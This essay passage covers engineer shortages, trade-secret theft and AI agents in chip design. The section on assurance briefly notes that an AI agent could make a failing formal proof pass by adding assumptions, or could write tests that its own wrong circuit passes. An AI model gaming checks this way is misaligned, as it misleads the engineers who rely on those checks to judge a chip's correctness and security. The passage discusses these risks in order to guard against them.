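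The length of the delay depends on the original shipping date, which news reports give differently. Reuters wrote that Nvidia had planned to ship in the second quarter of 2024, while Fortune described fourth-quarter shipments as the late end of an existing plan for the second half of the year. Nvidia made up for some of the lost supply by selling more of its older Hopper chips in the meantime.

According to Huang, the flaw made too many chips fail, but the good ones worked as intended. The main effect on customers was delay, so this is more a case of interrupted supply than of unsafe chips, although heat stress on a package could in principle also make it wear out early. Nvidia changed the masks before shipping in volume, so the flaw was also the kind that makes a project miss first-silicon success without putting users at risk.

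More verification engineers might not have prevented the Blackwell flaw, because the chip's logic seems to have been sound. Specialists in packaging and in how materials behave under heat were the most likely to foresee the problem, but even a large team of them could have missed it, because nobody had yet made this kind of package in such numbers.

The low turnover doesn't prove that Nvidia had enough people on the right team. Huang said that a Blackwell computer needed seven different chips, all designed from scratch and put into production at the same time. Patel and colleagues described the industry's engineering resources as already stretched, though they were discussing a rack that Nvidia wanted to bring to market within six months. A company can always take on more work than its staff can check, so if Nvidia had hired another thousand engineers, it might have used them to start an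 eighth chip.

Neither Siemens' surveys nor these accounts of Blackwell describe an AI accelerator that reached customers with a flaw or a hardware trojan because too few people had checked it. Such a case would be hard to recognise from outside the company. Investigators would need to find the flaw, work out which check should have caught it, and learn from the company's records that the check was missing or rushed for lack of staff. Chip companies seldom publish their bugs, and they have even less reason to publish their staffing plans.

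It would be even harder to blame a missed trojan on a lack of staff. A single microscope would need years to inspect one accelerator completely, so even a well-staffed laboratory could miss a malicious change. Investigators would have to show that the company had skipped a realistic check, such as having a second person review the last edits to the design files, and that nobody had been free to do it.

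## Whether competition for engineers leads to theft of chip technology

Theft leaves better public records than missed flaws do, because employers and prosecutors take it to court. The suggested link with the worker shortage runs through hiring. When experienced engineers are scarce, a company trying to catch up gains more by recruiting from a rival than by training beginners, so it makes generous offers. More engineers change employers, and some take documents with them:

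$$\text{thefts} = \text{engineers} \times \text{share who join rivals} \times \text{share of those who take secrets}$$

Suppose a company has 10,000 engineers, 4% of them join rivals each year, and one in 200 of those who leave takes something valuable. That makes two thefts a year. If competition for staff raises departures to 8%, thefts double to four, even if the share of leavers who steal stays the same. That share could also change. It might rise if recruiters pay extra for files, or fall if engineers in great demand don't need to bring any to get the job.

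Most moves between chip companies are legal. Engineers may use their general skill and judgement at a new employer, so a company can lawfully acquire much of a rival's tacit knowledge by hiring. An engineer who joins a competitor in violation of a valid non-compete agreement breaches her contract, even if she takes no information. Someone commits theft by copying, using or passing on information that its owner keeps secret, such as a process recipe, which lists the steps, materials and machine settings for making a chip. Techsoda's *TSMC Sues Former Senior VP Over Alleged Trade Secret Risk* reports that Taiwan's Trade Secrets Act allows up to five years in prison for this. Taiwan and South Korea also have separate laws, with heavier penalties, for technology they consider vital to the nation. Strictly speaking, espionage involves a foreign state, though newspapers often use the word for commercial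 theft too.

### TSMC's 2 nm process and Tokyo Electron

Engineer Chen Li-ming left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that makes chipmaking machines. *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞* (謝, 2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, he repeatedly asked two engineers still at TSMC for confidential information between 2023 and 2025. This included details of TSMC's 2 nm process, the generation after those used in leading accelerators in 2025. Prosecutors said he wanted Tokyo Electron to improve its etching machines and qualify to supply them for 2 nm production.

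Prosecutors charged the three on 27 August 2025 and later charged the subsidiary, which they said had a duty to supervise Chen Li-ming. In January 2026 they added charges over TSMC's "14 nm" secrets, which investigators had found on a Tokyo Electron drive (Focus Taiwan, *3 men, Tokyo Electron Taiwan indicted over new TSMC trade secret theft*, 2026). That legal category covers manufacturing technology at 14 nm and anything finer. The new charges involved another TSMC engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, and a Tokyo Electron employee who had deleted Chen Li-ming's photographs of the secrets.

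In April 2026 Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison and Chen Wei-chieh to six. The two engineers in the original case received three and two years. The Supreme Court rejected both Chens' appeals on 30 July, making their sentences final, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026). Tokyo Electron's subsidiary received a suspended penalty and must pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury, nearly $5 million in all. At the end of July, the employee who had deleted the photographs was still appealing against a suspended ten-month sentence.

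Chen Li-ming's change of employer clearly mattered, because he knew whom to ask. But prosecutors say the motive was to sell machines to TSMC, and a supplier would have that motive even without a shortage of engineers. The case therefore supports the claim that job moves create opportunities for theft, but gives little reason to blame a shortage.

### Lo Wei-jen's move to Intel

Lo Wei-jen worked at Intel for 18 years before joining TSMC in 2004. At TSMC, he helped bring the company's 5, 3 and 2 nm processes into mass production. He retired as a senior vice president and returned to Intel three months later, in October 2025.

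TSMC sued Lo on 25 November 2025. According to techsoda's account of the claim, TSMC had moved him in March 2024 to an office that advised its chairman and chief executive, where he no longer managed research. But TSMC alleges he kept asking research staff for meetings and data about future processes. At his exit interview on 22 July 2025, TSMC's chief lawyer reminded him of his non-compete agreement and asked about his plans, and he said he intended to join an academic institution. The information he allegedly obtained concerned the 2 nm process and its planned successor, A14, according to TechNode's *TSMC ex-executive accused of leaking trade secrets after joining Intel* (2025).

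The suit combines an alleged breach of contract with a suspicion of theft. In a statement quoted in The Standard's *TSMC files lawsuit against former executive on security concerns*, TSMC said there was a "high probability" that Lo would use its secrets or pass them on, which is a weaker claim than saying that Intel had received them. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told employees that he saw no merit in the allegations and that Intel forbids using other companies' confidential information.

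Taiwanese prosecutors opened their own investigation, and in late November investigators searched Lo's home and reportedly found boxes of papers, many about processes still under development. TrendForce's *TSMC Advanced-Node Materials Reportedly Found at Lo’s Residence Amid Controversial Intel Hire* (2025) attributes this to industry sources quoted by the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times, so it is much weaker evidence than a court finding. By mid-July 2026 the authorities had also asked to seize Lo's shares and property, but no ruling had been reported, according to *Taiwan Erases TSMC Executive From ITRI Website After He Joined Intel* (Zafar, 2026).

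Whatever the court decides, Intel's hiring of Lo fits the idea that some specialists are scarce even when there is a surplus of workers overall. Intel recruited Lo in the same year as one of its large rounds of job cuts. Very few people have led the introduction of three advanced processes, and no training programme could have produced another such person for Intel in time.

### Samsung's memory process and CXMT

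The Korean cases concern DRAM, the memory used in HBM. Samsung spent about 1.6 trillion won developing an 18 nm DRAM process that leaked in 2016 to CXMT, then a new Chinese company, according to *‘수십조원 피해’ 메모리 기술 유출, 고작 징역 6년4개월… 국민 90% “처벌 강화해야* (유, 2026). Some reports call it a 10 nm-class process, a term memory makers use for anything from 10 to 19 nm.

DIGITIMES reports that CXMT recruited former Samsung staff from the start. Two of them were Kim, a manager, and Jeon, a researcher, whom the courts identify only by surname. Investigators found that Kim had obtained data from people still working at Samsung. Jeon passed on more than 600 manufacturing steps, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung engineer sentenced to 7 years in prison*.

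A court sentenced Kim to seven years in prison in February 2025, and an appeal court reduced that to six in July, partly because he had cooperated with investigators. The Supreme Court then sent the case back because the lower courts had treated separate disclosures as one offence. On 23 April 2026, the Seoul High Court sentenced him to six years and four months and fined him 200 million won, according to the Miami Herald's *Ex-Samsung manager gets 6 years, 4 months in chip leak case*.

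A day earlier, another court had announced a seven-year sentence for Jeon. He was one of ten people whom prosecutors charged in 2025 over leaks to CXMT, according to Reuters' *Former Samsung Electronics researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026). *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a former Samsung manager convicted over the same process admitted wrongdoing for the first time at his appeal, and said that CXMT used Samsung's process. TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026) describes earlier testimony that the leak let CXMT skip years of research. Kim's first appeal shows that defendants may hope for shorter sentences in return for such admissions, but the courts had already convicted on other evidence.

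CXMT paid Jeon about 2.9 billion won over six years, including signing money and stock options, according to Wccftech's *Former Samsung Engineer Gets 7 Years in Prison*. Compared with what Samsung spent on the process, that is

$$\frac{2.9 \text{ billion}}{1{,}600 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.2\%$$

CXMT still had to pay other recruits and build its own fabs, so the theft didn't give it the process for almost nothing. The payments resemble an ordinary package for a senior engineer, so this kind of theft is hard to recognise from the job offer alone. CXMT had good reason to want both the recipe and the people, because a list of 600 steps is much more useful to a company that employs someone who has run them.

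### Covert recruitment in Taiwan

Chinese companies need permission to do business in Taiwan, so some hide their ownership to hire there. In March 2025 Taiwan's Investigation Bureau accused SMIC, China's largest foundry, of using a company in Samoa as cover to set up a subsidiary and recruit engineers through it. The bureau said it had investigated more than 100 cases of suspected illegal recruiting since late 2020, when it created a task force for such cases.

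Prosecutors were still bringing cases on 1 October 2026, when they charged a man in Taipei with running an unregistered office for a Chinese chip company and sought an 18-month prison sentence, according to Focus Taiwan's *Man indicted for running unregistered office for Chinese chip firm* (2026). Running such an office is illegal even if no one it hires takes files from their old employer, so the number of these cases is not a count of thefts.

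In a July 2026 indictment, prosecutors allege that a former deputy manager at TSMC, surnamed Chen, worked with a Hong Kong man, Ding Xiaohu, to set up a chip materials company in China. 吳 (2026) reports in *台積電前副理淪共諜！「藍海計畫」竊21件機密 遭起訴求刑7年* that Chen drew up a "Blue Ocean Plan" to hire Taiwanese engineers and use them to gain access to Taiwan's industry. Prosecutors had already accused Ding of recruiting Taiwanese soldiers for the Chinese military, and he died in custody during those proceedings. Chen allegedly copied 21 confidential TSMC files and took them home to study. TSMC noticed and reported him, and investigators recovered all the copies. Prosecutors are seeking a seven-year sentence, but no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

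### How much the shortage contributes

Prosecutors say Chen copied the files to convince the project's Chinese backers of his expertise. For a similar reason, a former SK hynix employee leaked secrets about image sensors, the chips that capture pictures in cameras, while applying for jobs at Chinese companies, including Huawei's chip unit. The Seoul High Court upheld his 18-month sentence, according to *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets* (Wang, 2026).

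In both cases the documents served like a reference for a job applicant. This weakens the argument that a shortage of engineers leads to theft, since an engineer whom every company wants shouldn't need stolen files to get hired. People whose skills are less rare, or harder for a new employer to judge, may have more reason to bring documents. If so, layoffs could lead to theft as easily as shortages do, because they leave more people looking for work.

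The timing of the CXMT leak also suggests other causes. It happened in 2016, years before the AI boom and the American forecasts of a worker shortage. China's government had begun investing heavily in chips two years earlier, and CXMT was entering an industry in which China had hardly any experience. CXMT was short of DRAM engineers because China wanted to build up that industry, and it would have been short of them even if Samsung, SK hynix and Micron had filled every job.

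American export controls have since given Chinese companies another reason to recruit abroad. Companies that can't buy the newest machines need engineers who can get more out of older ones, and the US rule restricting Americans from working in Chinese fabs made engineers from Taiwan and South Korea more valuable to them. Training more technicians in Arizona would not reduce that demand.

Official counts have risen, but they are hard to interpret. South Korean police recorded 9 cases of technology leaking abroad in 2021, 12 in 2022, 22 in 2023 and 27 in 2024, in all industries together. Over the same period the police set up a new national investigation office and ran special campaigns against such leaks. What they record depends on how hard they look:

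$$\text{recorded cases} = \text{actual cases} \times \text{share discovered}$$

If 90 leaks happened every year and the police went from finding 10% of them to finding 30%, the number of known leaks would rise from 9 to 27 with no increase in theft. Cases also reach court years after the event, as CXMT's did, so a rise in prosecutions in 2025 may result from hiring in 2016.

A fairer test would compare companies or specialities over time. If a shortage of workers drives theft, leaks should be most common in the specialities where experienced people are hardest to hire, and increase soon after rivals raise their offers. Employers have the personnel records for such a comparison, but they seldom want to publicise how often they lose secrets. For now, the cases show that thieves often use job moves and old colleagues, but are much weaker evidence that a general shortage of chip workers increases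 theft.

### What theft does to AI hardware

Stealing the manufacturing secrets of TSMC's 2 nm process doesn't damage the chips TSMC makes with it, so a cloud company that buys accelerators made on that process faces no new danger of wrong answers or hidden functions.

Stolen design files would be more worrying than stolen manufacturing information, because a complete layout would help someone planning a hardware trojan find where a small change would have a useful effect. Copying the files would not be enough, since the attacker would also need to get the change into the foundry's production. The information in the TSMC and Samsung cases was about manufacturing, and nothing in the reports suggests that anyone took the design of an AI accelerator.

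The larger effect is on who can make AI chips. CXMT has been gaining ground in DRAM, and making HBM requires experience with DRAM. A Chinese supplier of HBM would weaken American export controls, because memory is one of the parts Chinese accelerator designers struggle to obtain. Someone who thinks those controls make AI development safer should consider the leak a serious loss. Customers short of memory might welcome another manufacturer, regardless of how it learned the process.

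Theft could also reduce the supply of future chips if companies become less willing to pay for research that rivals may copy. This hasn't visibly happened in advanced chips. Samsung kept investing in memory after 2016, and its recent gains in HBM suggest that the leak didn't discourage it from investing.

### Restrictions on engineers' movement

According to 유, about 90% of South Koreans want tougher penalties for leaking technology. Longer prison sentences may deter some people, but those who expect never to be caught have little reason to care about them. Employers and governments can also try to make theft harder.

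Exit checks are cheap but easy to get around. TSMC says its exit interview with Lo produced only a misleading answer, and no check on departing staff would have stopped the two engineers who gave Chen Li-ming information while they still worked at TSMC. File monitoring has a better record. TSMC caught the deputy manager's copying, and investigators recovered everything before any known use in China.

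**Travel limits** address only some of the ways chip technology leaks. Taiwan requires people who work on core technologies with substantial state funding to get permission before visiting China, including for a period after they leave the job. This might make it harder for a company like CXMT to recruit them. It couldn't have prevented the leak to Tokyo Electron, which took place in Taiwan, or Lo's move to the United States.

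**Non-compete agreements** delay the transfer of knowledge, including knowledge that nobody can write down. Taiwanese law limits them to two years and requires employers to pay compensation. Even a two-year agreement starting at Lo's retirement would end in July 2027, before TSMC plans to start A14 production in 2028, so his knowledge of A14 could still be valuable. These agreements can also be hard to enforce, because California courts generally refuse to uphold them and a Chinese employer has little reason to help a Taiwanese court.

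Non-compete agreements also harm people who never steal anything. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) reports that after Michigan began enforcing non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, inventors there changed employers less often than inventors in states that still refused to enforce them. The drop was sharpest among inventors with narrow technical specialities. Process engineers are specialists of this kind. A student choosing between chips and software may reasonably avoid a career in which leaving a bad employer means two years away from her field.

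Less movement between companies would also slow learning. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006), in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, found that people in California's computer industry changed jobs more often than those in computer clusters elsewhere, and suggested that this was partly because the state doesn't enforce non-competes. They argued that job changes help good ideas reach the companies best able to use them. A strict ban on moving to competitors could stop engineers laid off by Intel from joining TSMC's fabs in Arizona. That would worsen the shortage, even though most of these engineers don't know the secrets the ban is meant to protect.

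**Higher pay** avoids that problem, but it is expensive as a defence against theft. Jeon received about 480 million won a year from CXMT. Samsung could have afforded to match that for one researcher, but it couldn't have known which one. A rise of 300 million won for each of 1,000 engineers with similar access would cost

$$1{,}000 \times 300 \text{ million} = 300 \text{ billion won a year}$$

or nearly a fifth of what it spent developing the whole process. Better pay makes more sense as a way of keeping experienced staff, with fewer thefts as a side benefit.

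For most engineers, stricter control of documents seems better than stricter limits on where they can work next. A company can limit who sees a complete recipe, record who opens it and investigate unusual copying, while leaving staff free to take their skills elsewhere. But photographs of a screen are harder to detect, and colleagues can't solve a problem together if each sees only a fragment of the process. Non-compete agreements are easier to justify for the few people who, like Lo, know a company's plans for several generations of chips, provided the company pays them properly for the time they have to wait.

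## Whether AI tools can replace scarce engineers

A chip company that can't hire enough engineers can also try to get by with fewer. In 2026, AI agents (programs in which a language model plans a task and runs other software to carry it out) began turning written descriptions of small chips into finished layouts. But the shortage covers very different jobs, and an agent that designs circuits well may not help a fab that lacks workers to install its machines.

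### Chips designed with AI

A New York University team used OpenAI's GPT-4 to design a simple 8-bit co-processor, the first manufactured chip designed through conversations with a language model, according to NYU Tandon's *ChipChat* (2024). Tom's Hardware pointed out that the model had turned plain English into hardware code but hadn't designed the whole chip.

Agents now do much more of the work. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, gave an agent 219 words of requirements for a processor, and in 12 hours it wrote the code, tested it and produced a layout. Two months later, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor 2.0*, reported that newer models and a rebuilt agent could handle tasks 80 times larger. In about 80 hours it designed VerTQ, an accelerator for one part of running a language model, with 5,129 arithmetic units. They estimate that VerTQ would cover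 5.7 square millimetres on a 16 nm process. A large AI accelerator die is far bigger, and its transistors are packed more densely:

$$\frac{800}{5.7} \approx 140 \text{ times the area}$$

In August the startup Architect Labs announced an accelerator called Redwood. Two people wrote the specification, and the company's AI system did the rest in under two weeks. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) repeats the company's figures, including tests that exercised more than 95% of the code in every block. Redwood runs on an FPGA, and its advertised speed on a Samsung process is an extrapolation. Peddie (2026), an industry analyst, calls it "a prototype and a projection" in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*. Frostbite, a processor architecture that AI agents designed, had also undergone only pre-manufacture tests by late November, according to Downing (2026) in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU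 architecture from scratch, startup claims*.

| Design | AI's part | Size | Manufactured? | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerCore processor, March 2026 | Everything after a short specification | 0.005 mm² | No | The agent, against a standard simulator |
| VerTQ accelerator, May 2026 | Everything after a short brief | About 5.7 mm² (estimate) | No | The agent, against a software version |
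| Redwood accelerator, August 2026 | Everything after a human specification | – | No, runs on an FPGA | The company's AI system, using commercial tools and its own |
| Student league chips, October 2026 | Drafts and revisions of the code | 0.04 and 0.15 mm² for the two best | Sent for fabrication | Students and design tools; professionals and mentors finished nine of the eleven |
| OpenAI's Jalapeño, 2025–2026 | Parts of the design | One die near the maximum printable size | Yes, as samples | OpenAI and Broadcom; outside analysts watched some tests |

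*From Prompts to Silicon* (2026), which describes the student chips, states that the language model didn't design a correct chip by itself. So far, nobody has manufactured any of the designs on which AI did nearly all the work.

Jalapeño is the most relevant example for the supply of AI chips, because it is a full-size accelerator on a TSMC 3 nm process. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), AI helped the team get from initial design to tape-out (sending the design for manufacture) in nine months. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the first hiring and still consider that extremely fast. OpenAI told them that AI had reduced the area of two kinds of computing unit by 8% and 10%.

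It is unclear how much labour this saved. In June OpenAI said only that its models had sped up "parts of the design and optimization process", and Tom's Hardware couldn't tell how extensively the companies had used AI. Shan and colleagues also credit heavy spending and an exceptional team. Jalapeño is good evidence that AI makes expert designers faster, but OpenAI still had to hire those experts.

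### Design and verification, task by task

*AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed record of which tasks AI does well. The team spent six months building a security accelerator with Anthropic's Claude and logged 232 pieces of work, of which 166 succeeded. The accelerator runs on an FPGA, so the record doesn't cover the layout of a custom chip.

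AI agents succeeded at writing the design in 5 of 7 logged tasks. Seven tasks are too few to give a reliable success rate, but VerTQ and Redwood also suggest that agents can write most of the code for a modest chip.

AI agents are well suited to building tests because they can write far more of them than a person would have the patience to. Krishna and colleagues' agent generated 918,000 test cases for a single circuit that adds and subtracts. Park and colleagues recorded 23 successes in 33 verification tasks.

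**Finding the cause of test failures** takes engineers a lot of time because a small change to a design can make thousands of tests fail (RISC-V International, *How We’re Using AI to Streamline RISC-V Regression Debugging*, 2026). Claude succeeded in 35 of 47 debugging tasks, but Park and colleagues also logged ten cases in which it reached a confident, plausible and wrong conclusion. Such a conclusion can waste more of an engineer's time than no answer.

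Formal proof can establish that a circuit has a stated property in every case the model covers. Redwood's AI system produced its own formal checks, but the company didn't say in its announcement how much specialist work they replaced. Wang (2026) warns in *Between Spark and Silicon* that a proof can't show that the engineer stated the right property. An AI agent could also get a failing proof to pass by adding assumptions that exclude the inputs that break it.

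**Physical layout** is harder to judge. In *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, Hsu took a small processor to a finished layout alone, using an ordinary consumer AI subscription. But in *Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this work and considered it unclear whether general-purpose coding agents could do the whole job reliably. In Park and colleagues' project, only 20 of 38 attempts to fit and optimise the circuit on the FPGA succeeded, and only 7 of 14 attempts to get the hardware running did.

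Park and colleagues think AI fails more often near the hardware because it can't detect what is wrong. When a mistake shows up in a file or a simulation, the AI can read it and try again. One fault in their study was a leftover command that jammed about one in 20 data transfers. It stayed hidden for weeks because the test software automatically recovered from each jam. If they are right, better sensors and logs would help AI with physical work as much as better models would. But the sample is small, and with 7 successes in 14, the true success rate could be from about 27% to 73%.

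Most chip teams already use some AI. In the 2026 survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, 82.8% of 604 participants said they used it in verification beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% called it broadly integrated, according to Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*. They mainly used it to debug, generate tests, and measure which parts of a design the tests had covered. Participants most often reported better productivity and faster debugging. The main barriers, which did not include cost, were fitting AI into existing tools, getting good data, and trusting or explaining its results.

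The 82.8% figure is weak evidence about agents, because the survey also counted older machine-learning and optimisation methods, and it doesn't measure saved labour. Verification Academy reports that verification still took 49% of project time on custom chips. Halving that time would shorten a project by about a quarter if nothing else changed.

### Why review limits the savings

An engineer who uses AI has to check the result. If writing a block takes $w$ hours, reviewing the AI's version takes $r$, and a share $p$ of versions need a correction that takes $c$, then

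$$\text{hours saved} = w - (r + p\,c)$$

In Park and colleagues' project a person reviewed everything, and about half of the outputs for which they tracked edits needed correcting. Suppose that writing a block takes eight hours, reviewing it takes two and correcting it takes three. The engineer saves

$$8 - (2 + 0.5 \times 3) = 4.5 \text{ hours}$$

If the block is so intricate that review takes six hours and correction four, she saves nothing.

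Krishna and colleagues call human review "the major bottleneck" for their agent. Wang adds that an agent can produce more versions than engineers can read or simulators can test, in which case writing code faster only adds to the backlog. Both points imply that AI replaces people who write code sooner than people who can judge it, who are already harder to hire.

### Work inside the fab

There is much less evidence on how much labour AI saves in fabs, and nobody seems to have published anything for a production line that is comparable to Park and colleagues' log.

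Tuning the process is the fab job most like design. A fab's machines produce more data than engineers can read, and software can search it for signs that a machine is drifting out of adjustment. AI can also propose new settings, but the fab still has to test them by running wafers through hundreds of steps. This takes weeks or months, and having more ideas would not remove the wait. Much of what process engineers know is also not written down, and companies keep the rest secret. A foundry could train a model on its own records, but it would then have to protect the model, which would contain many of its secrets.

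Maintenance combines diagnosis with manual work. If technicians spend two hours of a six-hour repair finding the fault, a perfect diagnostic tool would cut the repair to four hours. Six technicians could then do the work of nine. That would be a large gain for a fab short of technicians, but technicians would still have to open the machine and replace the part.

AI is less useful for installation. It can translate instructions and check drawings for mistakes, but it can't replace on-site workers such as the specialists TSMC flew to Arizona. Robots may eventually do some of their work, once equipment makers have shown that the robots can operate in a cleanroom without damaging machines or contaminating wafers.

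AI is therefore likely to ease the shortage of chip designers before it eases the shortage of fab workers, which is the one that delays new fabs. If AI halved the need for the 100,000 chip designers that SIA counts in the United States, 50,000 people would be free for other work, but few of them could maintain an etching machine without long retraining.

### Whether the design shortage will disappear

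The fast pace of progress supports the optimists' case. Krishna and colleagues went from a basic processor to an accelerator in about five months, while a conventional chip project, by their estimate, takes hundreds of people 18 to 36 months. The big design-software companies are now selling agents too. In 2026, Cadence announced what it calls a fully autonomous AI design engineer (Electronic Specifier, *Industry's first fully autonomous AI chip design engineer*). Its rival Synopsys planned to make a platform of seven specialised agents generally available by the end of the year (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Synopsys has advertised speed-ups of up to 50 times for one part of the work. Wang warns against applying such figures to a whole project, because vendors choose the task and the baseline.

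The main reason for doubt is that chip companies may use the savings to attempt harder chips. SemiAnalysis puts the growth in chip complexity at about 50% a year and the growth in design productivity at about 20%. If both rates continue, the effort needed for a leading chip grows by a quarter each year:

$$\frac{1.5}{1.2} = 1.25$$

A one-off doubling of productivity would then last

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.25} \approx 3.1 \text{ years}$$

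before companies needed as many engineers as they had at the start. A real 50-fold improvement would last more than 17 years, so the outcome depends on whether the vendors' numbers hold for whole projects. Cadence's own example points towards harder work with the same people: thousands of Nvidia engineers will each use agents to run hundreds of simulations.

Within a few years, AI will probably end the shortage of people who write routine design code and tests, and it may already have done so at companies that use it well. The shortage of people who can decide whether a large accelerator is ready to manufacture should last longer, because nobody has yet shown an AI agent making that decision well for a chip that large.

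### What happens to assurance

Replacing engineers with AI could improve assurance, since an agent can run checks that a tired team would skip. The risk is that the same kind of system writes the design, the tests and the explanation of why the tests are sufficient. Suppose an engineer asks for a circuit that "preserves throughput". The agent may misinterpret the request, build the wrong circuit and write tests that the wrong circuit passes. Wang describes the result as "internally coherent and externally wrong". A second AI model may miss the error if it was trained on similar data or works from the same mistaken specification.

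Park and colleagues found a hidden flaw of this kind in their accelerator, which signs digital messages. For each message, the accelerator generates candidate signatures and should reject any that contain a number outside certain limits, partly because such a signature could reveal something about the secret key. The circuit was supposed to check all 256 numbers in each group, but its memory delivered the last one or two after the circuit had accepted or rejected the signature. The accelerator still passed the full standard test, which compares its output with the expected answers for a fixed list of messages, because no message on the list triggered the fault.

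The team caught it by signing random messages and comparing every result with a trusted program. After the correction, 301,343 signatures produced no errors. With 95% confidence, that puts the error rate for random messages below

$$\frac{3}{301{,}343} \approx 1 \text{ in } 100{,}000$$

An attacker wouldn't choose messages at random, so results from random messages are weaker evidence of security than of reliability. Park and colleagues blame the standard test rather than the AI. They argue that a careful human team relying on that test would have shipped the same flaw, and their remedy works whether a person or an AI wrote the circuit.

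AI-written hardware isn't necessarily as secure as human-written hardware. Park and colleagues note that most research on AI-written circuits tests small pieces of code in simulation, and they don't claim that their accelerator resists attacks that measure its power consumption. Krishna and colleagues' agent also built an encryption circuit and checked it with standard examples and about 100,000 random inputs. Those tests show that the circuit encrypts correctly, but they can't show whether it leaks its key. For VerTQ, the human designers told the agent to leave out all error handling. That is reasonable in a demonstration, but attackers look for inputs that a design doesn't handle.

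Competition may push companies to trust AI too early. In *Trust in Verification with AI*, Murphy (2026) once expected verification teams to stay cautious but now doubts they will, because a rival willing to take more risk might get ahead. Wang proposes that the agent that changes a design should not be able to change the tests, assumptions or requirements it must meet. Siemens (2026) sells a related safeguard, which checks agents' work at every step against conventional design software that gives the same answer each time. With either measure, a person must still decide whether the requirements were right.

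### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

AI can look for flaws as well as create them. The agent that designed VerTQ found that its circuit for calculating exponentials was too inaccurate in some cases, and replaced the formula. Park and colleagues had a separate group of agents challenge important design decisions, and the group caught at least one wrong assumption. These are single examples, and neither project measured what share of hidden security flaws its agents would find.

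Software has already shown what happens when the search becomes cheap. Infosecurity Magazine (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported on the company's public ledger of flaws that its AI had found. A review counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers:

$$\frac{217}{217 + 4{,}866} \approx 4\%$$

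Some of the other flaws may be recent or trivial, or may have been fixed without anyone updating the ledger. Even so, flaws were clearly being found faster than they were being fixed.

A chip team faces the same problem with a firm deadline. It can correct any flaw it finds before manufacture, but each correction may invalidate earlier checks. Wang points out that changing one line of code can alter the timing across much of a chip. A team with 500 credible reports of flaws and a month until tape-out, when the design is sent for manufacture, has to choose which to investigate, and that choice takes the same scarce judgement as review. After manufacture, firmware can work around only some flaws, and the rest need a respin, which means revising the design and manufacturing the chip again.

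Knowing about many flaws in chips already in data centres still helps if the owner can limit who runs programs on those chips or turn off the affected feature. The owner is worse off if attackers with similar AI tools find the flaws as quickly, because the owner may have no complete repair to install.

### Where the next experts would come from

Verification engineers have traditionally learned judgement by writing tests, reading failed simulations and tracing faults, which is the work AI now does best. A writer for SemiWiki expects AI agents to turn these engineers from tool operators into "verification scientists" who judge results at intermediate steps. It is hard to see how a graduate would become good at that job without having done the earlier one. Foster, of Siemens, has reported both the view that AI will support verification engineers rather than replace them and a need to develop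 the next generation of experts.

If companies hire fewer beginners, the damage will take years to appear. Suppose that a company has 100 experts and loses 10% of them each year. It hires 20 graduates annually, and half of them become experts after eight years, which exactly replaces the losses. In 2027 it halves its graduate hiring because AI does the routine work. Nothing changes until 2035, when only five new experts arrive to replace ten. The number of experts then falls gradually towards

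$$\frac{5}{0.10} = 50$$

Hiring more graduates in 2035 wouldn't help until 2043. The same delay makes experienced process engineers scarce after layoffs.

If AI can judge designs as well as people by 2035, the company may not need 100 experts, and the missing graduates won't matter. Managers who cut junior posts now are betting that AI will be that good. If they are wrong, there will be too few people to decide whether AI-designed chips are safe to make.

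AI may also bring in people who would never have entered the field. *From Prompts to Silicon* describes a league in which students used a language model to write and revise circuits. Two winning student designs passed all the physical checks needed for fabrication. Hsu did similar work without an employer. A beginner who builds a complete small chip in weeks sees more of the process than one who spends a year maintaining tests for a single block. Whether the beginner learns to recognise a bad design depends on how much of the checking she does herself.

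Companies could protect junior engineers' learning by having them diagnose some failures before they see the AI's answer, or by planting known flaws for them to find. Both methods slow a project down. An engineer trained this way can also leave for a competitor, so each company has a reason to let its rivals do the training.
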